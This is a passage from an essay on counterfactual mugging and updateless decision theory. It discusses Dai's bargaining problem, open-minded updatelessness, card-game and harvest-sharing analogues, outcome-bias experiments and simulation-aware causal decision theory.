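Writing a successor that calculates the digit and pays only if paying turns out to be worthwhile would not help, because Omega asks only when the digit is even, so the successor can already infer this from being asked. The argument depends on the AI not having known the digit when it wrote the program. It shows that a weak reasoner should want a successor that pays, but not that a strong reasoner should imagine it was once weak.

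### Dai's bargaining problem

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) replaces Omega's prize with a deal between two agents. One wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and the other only the number of staples. Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi, and that the digit determined what kind of universe Omega made and who controls it:

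| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | Paperclips it could produce | Staples it could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (actual) | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

Each universe can produce the paperclips or the staples, but not both. The paperclip maximiser confirms that the digit is odd. The staple maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe, because both would have agreed to exchange control before either knew the digit. For the paperclip maximiser, keeping control offered an even chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips, and exchanging it offered an even chance of 10²⁰. The deal was ten billion times better in expectation, but honouring it now means getting no paperclips.

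Dai finds both answers troubling. If the paperclip maximiser should give up the universe, then it should honour a deal it would have made without knowing something it now knows. Dai asks how far this should go, and whether it should also honour deals it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if it should keep the universe, it is hard to see why it should have accepted the exchange beforehand.

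Nesov at first proposed judging a policy from the knowledge shared by the agents who have to coordinate, even if none of them ever had exactly that knowledge. In the original mugging, the agent on tails and its counterpart on heads differ only over the result of the toss, so the agent sets aside just that fact. But both maximisers can calculate the digit of pi, so their shared knowledge excludes the even universe, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer.

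This rule gives a principled answer to Carlsmith's puzzle about what to remember and what to forget. It would also explain why the agent may take Omega's presence for granted, if only selves who meet Omega need to coordinate. However, a self who meets No-mega also stands to gain or lose by the agent's answer, and the rule leaves open whether to include that self. When someone asked whether the rule meant refusing Omega in the version with pi, Nesov accepted that it did, as long as the case stood alone. That reversed the conclusion of his 2009 post, where he treated the digit and the coin as essentially the same.

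Dai replied that if Omega had explained everything before the paperclip maximiser could calculate the digit, and had let it rewrite its own decision theory, it would surely have become an agent that later hands over the universe. Nesov changed his mind more than once. He noticed that learning the digit seems to make the outcome worse whatever the digit is, since whoever has control then has no reason to share, and the 10²⁰ paperclips or staples are lost. In the end he said he no longer knew the right decision or how to think about such cases, and Dai said he was in a similar state.

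Dai gives a practical example of the problem in which two people build an AI together. They want different things from it and don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals. They can agree now on how much weight to give each goal, but they will probably think the weights are wrong once they know more. Or they can let the AI set the weights after it has worked out the facts, but then they lose the chance to make a deal that both would accept before knowing those facts. A commenter applied the same point to a single person with conflicting values, who might do better not to merge them into a fixed compromise too early.

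### Revising the prior without updating

An agent that meets Omega without warning had never thought of the offer, let alone assigned it the right probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a new possibility in this way. They propose letting the agent replace its prior without conditioning on what it has observed.

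The agent proceeds as follows:

1. On becoming aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of that possibility then.
2. Using that revised prior, it looks for the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. It considers only policies that fit what it has already done, and follows the best of them from then on.

They contrast this with closed-minded updatelessness, in which the agent keeps to its old plan no matter what it has thought of since. That plan may not cover a situation the agent had failed to imagine.

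Macé and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a perfect predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does. If a normal predictor foresees that she will always dare, it swerves to avoid a crash, so Alice adopts the policy of always daring and expects 0. She then sees the predictor dare, and considers for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever she does.

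Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above one tenth. If she considers both types equally likely in advance, daring is worth −5, so she swerves and survives. If she decides c should have been 5 percent, daring is worth only −0.5, so she sticks to daring.

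In the second case she will crash. If her policy is to dare, a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the predictor in front of her must be crazy. An updating agent would draw that conclusion and swerve. An open-minded agent has changed its view of what it should have expected, but it still does not treat the predictor's behaviour as evidence about which policy to follow.

A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. If he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define another version of the theory, in which the agent doesn't revise a plan if the revision would make the agent exploitable in this way. They show that no version can both always avoid exploitation and always choose the best policy under the revised prior. They prefer the version that chooses the best policy,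 even though it is sometimes exploitable.

The proposal makes good sense of Nesov's case. The agent never gave heads a probability of one half, but on hearing the offer it can recognise that it should have, and so it pays. But if a friend mentions No-mega before the agent pays, the agent must also decide what probability it should have given No-mega. Macé and colleagues leave that to a separate theory of priors. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities unchanged. That would preserve equal odds for heads and tails, but it does not determine how much probability a newly imagined predictor should receive. The rule also has critics, because thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to change the old ratios.

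In a discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader suggested that Alice could have avoided the problem by reserving some probability from the start for "all the hypotheses I have thought of are wrong". The reply was that this might make her more cautious about committing, but it would not tell her what to do once she thinks of crazy predictors specifically. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), the philosopher Chloé de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the common view that it can handle new possibilities only by using defective catch-all propositions of this sort. If she is right, becoming aware of Omega may not require departing from the ordinary theory of belief. An updateless agent would still have to decide whether to judge its policy from its state of knowledge before or after it became aware of Omega.

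### Demski's case for eventually learning

In 2024, Abram Demski defended open-minded updatelessness with a version of the mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week for as long as the agent would have paid on tails. After a year, an agent who pays has lost $5,200 on tails and would have gained $520,000 on heads. By the original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a bargain as the first, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to lose patience, particularly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

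Demski's more general argument concerns where the prior comes from. We usually assume that an agent in one of these puzzles has learned how its world works, and therefore uses the probabilities stated in the puzzle. To have learned this, it must have started with a broad prior that gave weight to many strange possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops giving them that weight. Demski imagines a prior that gives a probability of one half to being born in Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth, although it can see that it is not in Lizard World, because refusing is part of the policy that Lizard World's inhabitants reward.

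This is the No-mega problem on a larger scale. One commenter objected that an updating agent can also start with a foolish prior, and might give up apples for life in the hope of a reward after death. Demski thought the problem was much worse for updateless agents, because an updating agent can at least dismiss the worlds it has learned it is not in. Another commenter replied that worlds rewarding one policy might balance worlds rewarding its opposite. Demski admitted that he had overstated how reliably a broad prior would go wrong, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

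Demski suggests that the agent judge its policy using its beliefs from some point in its past, and move that point forward over time without limit. Such an agent might pay Omega for the first few weeks and stop once it judges from a time after it learned how the coin landed. Demski offers this as one possible condition on learning and does not insist that rationality requires it. An agent judging by its original prior would rather commit to paying forever than follow such a plan. Demski answers that this counts against the plan only if the original prior deserves trust. We are often unsure which prior we would endorse on reflection, and someone designing an AI with two candidate priors would want it to find out which was right rather than compromise between them permanently.

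He also sketches a calculation in which the two branches bargain. Omega will come five times, and the agent starts with $500 in either branch. Instead of adding the final balances, the agent maximises their product, which gives great importance to not ruining either branch:

| Payments on tails | Final balance on tails | Final balance on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
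| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice. Demski acknowledges that this is only a toy example. The agent in the branch that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to join the bargain unless the payments are part of a larger exchange.

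### Soto's criticism

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) treats the choice of standpoint as a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its later actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its actual situation, but others can exploit this, as the normal predictor does with Alice. If the agent instead keeps its actions independent of what it learns, it is harder to exploit, but in a game of Chicken it may crash into a driver who was never going to swerve. The best degree of dependence varies with the agent's prior, and the agent has to choose it before it has the information it would need to judge that prior.

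Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents are not afraid of information. They can learn anything and respond as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed and said his argument already assumed this. The best policy under an agent's prior can make its action depend on a new fact. But agents with different priors will favor different policies, and two drivers who each begin confident that the other will give way may both commit to not giving way. Soto accepts that updatelessness is right for an agent that only wants the highest expected value under its prior, but he argues that such agents may do worse on average in complicated environments because they keep acting on the priors they started with.

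He doubts that open-mindedness escapes the trade-off, since it is another way of choosing which facts to respond to. A defender of the proposal answered that if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, it can stop while still following the theory. If it knows of no such reason, assuming that open-mindedness will do more harm than good seems arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a standard for judging choices, but the theory still doesn't protect an agent from an opponent the agent has not yet imagined.

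Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, updating on calculations but not on observations. The answer then depends on whether the agent has calculated the digit of pi itself. The table assumes that the agent started with even odds in each case and that Omega can establish what the agent would have done in the other branch.

| Agent | Coin | Digit known only from Omega | Digit the agent has calculated |
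|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on everything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updates only on its own calculations | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Updates on nothing | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The compromise never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it doesn't require the agent to act for the sake of worlds where arithmetic is different. The commenter admitted that an agent following it would lose money if muggings based on mathematical facts were common, but did not expect them to be. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is philosophically disputed, and that other agents might profit by refusing to respond to calculations. An agent could try to protect itself with a binding commitment, but it would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much about anything.

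### How far back to go

Carlsmith sympathises with updateless theories and does not think that giving up money for certain is a decisive objection to them. He is more worried that nobody can say what these theories recommend. If a policy must be best from some earlier standpoint, that standpoint could be just before Omega arrived, in childhood, or before one had any evidence at all. Many people grew up with religious beliefs that they now reject, and would not want to follow the policy that seemed best to them then. One could instead imagine a child with an adult's wisdom, but one would still have to decide what the child knows and what it must not know.

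Carlsmith finds the most distant standpoint no more helpful. In Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who knows nothing about who they will be or what world they will live in might choose a policy of paying the driver in town. Or they might choose never to get into the car, to discourage their younger self from foolish trips into the desert. Carlsmith also adds the deliberately absurd option of carving statues of square circles in the sand to please logically impossible gods. A rule against giving up value for certain would exclude many such policies, but anyone who recommends paying Omega has already rejected that rule.

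This worry is weaker in Nesov's original case than it is for digits of pi or for agents with no evidence at all. Setting aside the result of one coin toss is a small, well-defined change, and everyone can agree on the resulting probability. But they agree because the case is described in a way that leads us to ignore the result of the toss and keep what we know about Omega. An agent that wants a general theory still needs a reason for doing both.

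One of Carlsmith's readers suggested judging the policy from the present moment, as an agent does when it makes a general commitment in advance. In a later exchange, Carlsmith agreed that if a commitment literally removes the choice, someone who keeps it does not violate the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, because they have nothing left to decide. He limited this to commitments a person has actually made, and noted that we usually think keeping a promise is still a choice.

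## The same structure in card games and insurance

In a game with known rules, the players can work out the odds before the deal, so it is easier to say which standpoint a policy should be judged from. Such a game can also put a player in the position of Nesov's agent without a superhuman predictor. It only needs someone who treats the player in one branch according to what they expect the player to do in another.

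*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a game of this kind. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states p, his probability that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she holds. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play only once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

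Bob does best by stating what he really believes. If he gives a high card probability b, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p equals b. Alice simply wants p to be as low as possible. She has four policies, and the table assumes that Bob knows which one she follows:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
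| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice always shows a low card, Bob can infer from her silence that the card is high. If she never shows a card, he learns nothing and says one half. Because half the cards are high, Bob's estimates average one half under every policy. But an estimate of 1 costs Alice four times as much as an estimate of one half, so she does best when his estimate is always one half. Showing half of her low cards is also worse for her than showing none, because her silence then raises Bob's estimate to two thirds, and her average loss is about 33¢.

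The better policy, keeping her card hidden, costs Alice money only when the card is low. She could then show it and lose nothing instead of 25¢. Hiding the card would have saved her 75¢ if it had been high, but she can see that it is low. A low card therefore corresponds to tails and a high card to heads, and Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

A CDT agent with a low card shows it, because this causes Bob to answer zero. A reader of *Is EDT correct*, a LessWrong post, expected an EDT agent to do the same, hurting its counterfactual selves. Bob can predict this, so both kinds of agent lose an average of 50¢. If Alice follows UDT, she stays silent and loses only 25¢.

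Bob is only trying to be accurate. Unlike Omega, he makes no offer and has no plan to reward or punish anyone, so the problem is harder to dismiss as a trick. Officials face a similar problem when reporters ask about rumours. If an official denies every false rumour, a refusal to comment confirms a true one. To keep secrets, the official must therefore sometimes refuse to comment on a false rumour, even when denying it would be more convenient.

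Bob still has to know something about Alice. If he assumed that everyone shows low cards, silence would cost her $1 with either card, and she would do better to show a low one. Suppose he confidently classifies her as someone who shows only low cards or someone who never shows a card. Silence is then the better policy only if he is right more than about 78 percent of the time, whereas Omega needed only 50.5 percent. A close friend might be that accurate, but a stranger playing a single round might not.

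### Sharing a harvest

Insurance between neighbours can have the same structure. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives a small numerical example, restated here in terms of grain. Suppose that each year one of two farmers, Ana and Ben, harvests 100 sacks and the other harvests none, with equal chances. Grain does not keep until the next year. Each farmer's utility for a year is the square root of the number of sacks they eat, so 100 sacks are worth 10 and 50 sacks are worth about 7.07.

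A farmer who never shares or receives anything expects a utility of 5, the average of 10 and 0. If the lucky farmer always gives half to the other, each gets a utility of 7.07 for certain. So before they know whose fields will do well, both would welcome an agreement to share.

Now suppose there will be only one harvest, and Ben would share with Ana only if he expected her to share with him. If he predicts her choice correctly, a policy of sharing gives her an expected utility of 7.07, and a policy of keeping everything gives her 5. But once the grain has grown on Ana's land, giving away 50 sacks lowers her utility from 10 to 7.07, and Ben has nothing to give her in return. Ana is in the same position as Nesov's agent on tails, except that she is asked to give something up because she has been lucky.

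However, Ben goes hungry if Ana keeps the grain, and she may care about that, whereas nobody does if Omega doesn't get its $100. To make the cases match, we have to assume, as economists usually do in such models, that Ana cares only about her own meals.

### What keeps the lucky farmer paying

Real neighbours usually expect more than one harvest. Kocherlakota asks why a rich person would give to a poor person they don't care about when no outside authority enforces the agreement. He answers that the rich person is sure to be poor again some day and will then want help. If either fails to help the other, both can stop sharing for good, which is the worst outcome either can credibly threaten.

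Let β be the weight a farmer gives to next year's utility compared with this year's. If Ana shares and the arrangement continues, her total is

7.07 + 7.07β + 7.07β² + … = 7.07 / (1 − β)

If she keeps this year's harvest and each farmer then lives alone, it is

10 + 5β / (1 − β)

Sharing is at least as good if β is about 0.586 or more.

| Weight on next year (β) | Total from sharing equally | Total from keeping everything now | Better for Ana now |
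|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 10.0 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 15.0 | Keep |
| 0.6 | 17.7 | 17.5 | Share |
| 0.9 | 70.7 | 55.0 | Share |

Kocherlakota uses a β of 0.5 to show that equal sharing can fail, but the farmers can still agree on a smaller transfer. If the lucky one gives 36 sacks and keeps 64, she gets a utility of 8 this year and expects 7 in each later year, for a discounted total of 15. She would get the same total by keeping everything, so 36 sacks is the largest fixed transfer that the expected future benefits give her reason to make.

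The published version of this work, Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), shows that if people are patient enough, the best arrangement they can sustain eventually insures them fully. If they are less patient, even the best arrangement leaves each person bearing some of their own risk.

Employers and workers can insure each other in a similar way. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm that protects a worker against swings in the market wage. Either side can leave without penalty, so the worker is tempted to quit when the market wage is high, and the firm is tempted to hire someone cheaper when it is low. A contract is self-enforcing if neither side ever has an incentive to break it. In the best such contract, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages around it, and the contract wage moves only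 as far as it must to stay within the current range. For example, if the worker earns $20 an hour and the range becomes $22 to $27, the wage rises to $22.

The contract therefore never requires either side to give up more than continuing the relationship is worth to them. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain that a party accepts a sacrifice now because it expects benefits in return. An updateless agent has no such limit, since it pays Omega even when the relationship has no future.

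Something like this limit appears in records of what people consume. If villagers insured each other fully, a household's consumption would follow the village's total income, and the household's own luck would make no further difference. Earlier studies had found that a household's own income did matter. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, tested whether the temptation to break agreements could explain this, using six years of data on 106 households in three villages in southern India. Their model fitted the data better than full insurance did, and it accounted for how consumption responded to changes in income. It explained differences between households less well, because the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted.

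This evidence can show how people behave but not how they should. It weakens the suggestion that village insurance works because everyone simply does what they would have agreed to before the harvest. The role of altruism is also unclear. Ligon and colleagues cite research from India and Pakistan in which it helped sustain transfers, and research from the Philippines that found little sign of it.

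### When there is no next time

In the repeated harvests, a CDT agent with a β of 0.9 shares its grain because sharing causes its neighbour to help later, and an EDT agent also shares. Neither needs to care about what would have happened if the other farm had done well, and the neighbour doesn't need to predict anything, because he can see whether Ana paid last time. Paying under these conditions is an investment in Ana's own future, so it doesn't support updateless theories over their rivals.

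Ligon and colleagues note that β can include the chance that the arrangement will continue. The first row of the harvest table, where β is zero, therefore describes a single harvest with no later dealings. This removes everything that kept Ana paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the grain.

Knowing which harvest is the last can prevent sharing from the start. Suppose Ana and Ben both follow CDT and know there will be exactly ten harvests. Whoever is lucky in the tenth year will keep everything, because there is no future help to protect. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so sharing then can't secure help in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so they never start sharing. An updateless farmer can still share in the tenth year if she expects the other to judge correctly whether she would share.

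Ligon and colleagues point out that penalties for breaking an agreement can prevent this collapse, and they mention social stigma, pressure from neighbours, and a reprimand from the village council. In the example, giving away 50 sacks lowers the lucky farmer's utility by about 2.93 units, so a penalty of 3 units would make even a CDT agent share in the final year. Such a penalty works like the third-party contract that Nesov's agent had no chance to sign.

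The table compares these situations, assuming in the last three rows that the other party reads the agent correctly.

| Situation | Later benefit to the payer | CDT and EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated harvests, β = 0.9 | Help in bad years | Share | Share |
| Single harvest, no penalty | None | Keep | Share |
| Low card in a single game | None | Show it | Stay silent |
| Omega's request on tails | None | Refuse | Pay |

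### Intuitions about insurance and promises

Some defenders of paying compare Omega's request to an insurance premium. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 for a year of fire insurance that would pay out $300,000. If there is no fire, the homeowner is $1,000 poorer, yet few people would call the purchase a mistake. But the homeowner paid before anyone knew whether the house would burn, and would have had no reason to pay if they had known it wouldn't. CDT and EDT also recommend buying insurance on good enough terms.

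A closer comparison would be with an insurer that collects its premiums at the end of the year. It bills only the people whose houses did not burn, and no contract forces them to pay. After a fire, it pays only those it expects would have paid the bill in a year without one. Many people would probably pay such an insurer. But they would probably want cover for the next year, and they would have spent the past year knowing that they were protected. Nesov's agent has had no such comfort, because it heard about Omega's offer and the result at the same time.

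Promises raise a similar difficulty. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, addressed to Carlsmith, Nate Soares discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, who must decide whether to pay the driver after she has brought him to town. People pay because they gave their word, and Soares regards this sense of honour as a "shadow" of the correct reasoning. He says the hitchhiker should imagine that refusing to pay a driver who accurately predicts his choice means dying in the desert, even though he is already at a cash machine when he decides.

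Carlsmith replied that an objector might call this false, since the hitchhiker is already in town and will still be there if he keeps his money. Soares accepted this as a legitimate objection to his position, unlike the complaint that he gives up a guaranteed payoff. But he thinks the hitchhiker gives up nothing, because reaching town and then refusing to pay was never a real possibility.

Even if Soares is right about the hitchhiker, his argument does not extend to counterfactual mugging, because an agent can refuse Omega on tails without contradicting anything it has seen. Alice can likewise show her low card, and Ana can keep her grain, without any such contradiction. Someone can therefore accept that honour matches good reasoning in the hitchhiker's case and still think it gives no reason to pay Omega, to whom the agent has promised nothing.

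Defenders of paying can answer that our practices still lend their view some support. Before the harvest, both farmers want the lucky one to share, but a lucky CDT agent will share only if stigma, reputation or the prospect of future help gives it a reason to. Perhaps these incentives are needed only because the agent's way of choosing is defective. A CDT agent can reply that sharing becomes rational because the incentives change its consequences. This is the same dispute as the earlier one about binding, and the farmers example does not settle it.

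Insurance and promises show that the pattern of payoffs in Nesov's case is familiar, and that groups gain when their members can rely on each other to pay. They give much weaker support for paying Omega, because our approval of people who pay also reflects concern for the person in need, the value of keeping one's word, and the hope of being helped in turn. The single card game involves none of these. Someone who would refuse Omega can see that their card is low and show it to Bob to save 25¢, without betraying anyone's trust.

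## What cannot be seen from within one branch

An agent that pays Omega on tails sees only the branch in which its policy loses, as does a player who keeps a low card hidden from Bob. The loss is certain, while every reason to pay depends on what happens on heads, which the agent cannot observe. This makes the choice harder to judge for anyone in the tails branch, including the agent.

### The only payers in view have lost

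In the earlier example of a thousand payers and a thousand refusers, Omega tosses a separate coin for each person, and exactly half of each group see tails.

| Group | Total for the 500 who saw tails | Total for the 500 who saw heads | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | −$50,000 | +$5,000,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refusers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A reporter who interviews only the people Omega asked for money sees just the tails results. However many she interviews, every payer will have lost $100, because the people who won money got heads and so aren't in her sample.

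She can correct the mistake by finding the people who saw heads, or by working out from Omega's terms what her sample leaves out. The agent knows those terms too, so it will draw the wrong conclusion from the sample only if it forgets how the coin selected the cases. "Everyone I know who paid Omega regretted the expense" is therefore a poor argument against the policy of paying. However, an agent makes no mistake if it accepts the whole table and still refuses to pay because it already knows which column it is in.

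The table also makes the case for paying look more solid than it is in Nesov's problem. With 2,000 separate tosses, the winners are real people and the reporter could count their money. Suppose instead that Omega tosses one coin for everybody. If it lands tails, the payers lose $100,000 between them and nobody wins. The policy of paying was still worth an average of $4,950 per person before the toss, but no survey afterwards could find that gain. Nesov's agent is in this second situation, with one coin that was always going to land tails, so the claim that payers do better is a claim about what would have happened.

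### Judging a decision by its luck

Knowing how a decision turned out tends to affect people's opinion of it, even when the result was due to chance. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested it by giving 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 percent of patients. His physician decides to go ahead.

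The students rated such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all matched pairs, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. Each student rated both versions of a story, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made this difference smaller.

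Baron and Hershey stated the odds because an outcome can otherwise be fair evidence about a decision. If all we know about a crash is that it happened, we can reasonably suspect that somebody ignored a warning. We can also use a result to estimate the odds for next time, just as we can draw cards from an unfamiliar deck to estimate how many are red. Neither reason applied to the students, since they knew everything relevant that the physician knew. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. The bias may arise because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, although a second experiment found only mixed evidence for this explanation.

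In a third experiment, forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the results. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, the rating still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he learned that he would have lost and 9.3 if he learned that he would have won.

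Both effects would count against someone who paid Omega on tails, because the payer has lost $100 and refusing would have cost nothing on the same toss. Paying looks better only when compared with what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and the people in the experiment were told only what a different choice would have brought. None of these experiments involved a predictor, so they are indirect evidence about how people would judge a payer.

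Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps, about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations, are large for an experiment of this kind. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1988 study and marks it successful.

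Only 44 participants in the replication said that outcomes should not affect the rating, and even they showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. Either the principle that outcomes should not count is less popular than Baron and Hershey's small group of students suggested, or many people understand "a good decision" to mean one that worked. The study used only one story, and without a group that was told nothing about the outcome, we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

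Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored the trainees' diagnostic decisions out of ten, where 5 or less meant insufficient. The same decision averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. But the diagnoses were ambiguous, so the supervisors had more reason than Baron and Hershey's students to take a bad outcome as a sign that the trainee had missed something.

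Refusers judge paying by a coin toss that went badly, but this is not outcome bias, because Nesov's agent knows that the coin landed tails before it decides anything. Baron and Hershey treat information as irrelevant to the quality of a decision if it becomes available only after the decision, as when a physician could not have known that his patient would die. Under CDT and EDT, the agent's choice is judged by the evidence it has when it chooses, which is how Baron and Hershey think one should judge a physician.

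Their method also requires a decision with two possible results, so that people's ratings of it after each result can be compared. On tails, paying has only one result, the loss of $100. An agent that binds itself before the toss can either win or lose, so the accusation of outcome bias can be fair there. Someone who calls the commitment wise after heads and foolish after tails is judging it by how the coin landed. CDT and EDT don't have this bias, because under both theories the commitment is rational whichever way the coin lands. Under these theories, paying is a mistake only for an agent that makes the decision after tails. A defender of paying has to explain why such an agent should not act on what it knows, and the psychology of outcome bias doesn't help explain that.

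### An offer that nobody can check

On tails, an honest Omega and a swindler behave identically. Each says that a coin landed tails, describes a prize the agent might have won, and asks for $100. The swindler can do this without a coin, $10,000 or any ability to predict people. In Nesov's version, the agent's only evidence of the prize is Omega's word, so the $10,000 belongs in the calculation only because the problem stipulates that Omega is honest.

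A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* demonstrated this by posting as Omega, announcing that a fair coin had landed tails and asking every reader for $100. One reader replied, "I don't believe you", and another said this Omega had forgotten to give them sufficient reason to believe it. Although the post was a joke, it was a fair test because it contained everything the real Omega says on tails.

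We can work out how much trust a real agent would need. Let g be the proportion of such requests that come from a genuine Omega, one that is both honest and able to predict. For every genuine request on tails, there is an equally likely case of heads in which a payer would receive $10,000. A policy of paying everyone who makes the request therefore has an average value, per request, of

g × $10,000 − $100

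This is positive only if g is above 1 percent. If one request in a thousand is genuine, the payer loses an average of $90 per request. Most people would put the proportion far below 1 percent for a stranger on the street, so even an updateless agent should keep its money under any reasonable prior.

A swindler might respond by promising $10 million instead of $10,000, which costs him nothing and lowers the required proportion to one in 100,000. The agent should therefore become more suspicious as the promised sum rises, because a genuine Omega has to pay out on heads and a swindler never does. If many people were known to hand over $100 on hearing this story, more swindlers would tell it, and g would fall.

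One commenter suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept such promises. The agent could then learn about the other branch from people whose coins had landed heads. Their testimony would have to show that Omega rewards only those who would have paid on tails, because if it also rewarded refusers, nobody would have a reason to be a payer.

Even an excellent record is incomplete. If a person saw heads, Omega never asked them for $100, so we don't know from that toss whether they would have paid. Nor do we know whether Omega would have given the prize on heads to a person who paid on tails. To check that Omega rewards the right people, an observer has to follow the same people through several tosses, or know them well enough to say what they would have done. Nesov's agent gets only one toss, but it could still learn from other people's tosses.

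A real benefactor could supply other evidence by depositing the $10,000 with a bank before the toss, publishing the terms, and tossing the coin in front of witnesses. An agent that saw tails would then have good reason to believe that the money had been available. It would still need some reason to think that the benefactor could distinguish agents that would pay from agents that would refuse.

None of this supports refusing Nesov's Omega, whose honesty and accuracy are given. Under CDT and EDT, the agent refuses after tails even if the $10,000 is on the table in front of it. Doubt about the offer matters only to people who would otherwise pay. Because of that doubt, their theory need not make them easy victims in ordinary life, where they should usually turn the stranger away for the same reason as everybody else.

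### The agent may be part of the prediction

So far the agent has known which branch it is in, but it can't be sure of that if it might be the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction. An early commenter on Nesov's post concluded that he should hand over the $100 because he couldn't tell whether he was real or simulated.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, uses this possibility to argue that an agent following CDT would pay. The argument assumes that Omega runs a simulation only if the coin lands heads. One agent then hears the request whichever way the coin lands: the real one on tails, and the simulated one on heads. Suppose the agent considers these equally likely and cares only about the real person's money. With Nesov's figures, CDT values paying at

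½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = $4,950

and refusing at nothing. The agent should pay.

This is the same figure as before the toss, but the one half is now the agent's credence that it is a simulation, and therefore that the real coin landed heads. The calculation is ex post throughout. This agent pays because it doubts that the coin landed tails, whereas an updateless agent would pay without that doubt.

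A commenter objected that CDT cannot let a choice influence an earlier prediction. The reply was that the simulated agent chooses first, Omega then makes its prediction, and the real agent hears from Omega only afterwards, so the influence runs forwards in time. Unusually, the agent doesn't know which of the two choices it is making. Another commenter compared this to someone who knows from family stories that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. This kind of ignorance is ordinary, and CDT can handle it.

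The value of paying depends on when Omega runs the simulation. In the version by Nesov's early commenter, Omega runs it before tossing the coin. The simulated payment then secures the prize only if the coin lands heads, so its expected value is $5,000. With equal credence in being real or simulated, the expected value of paying is $2,450. This still favors paying, but the value no longer matches the updateless figure.

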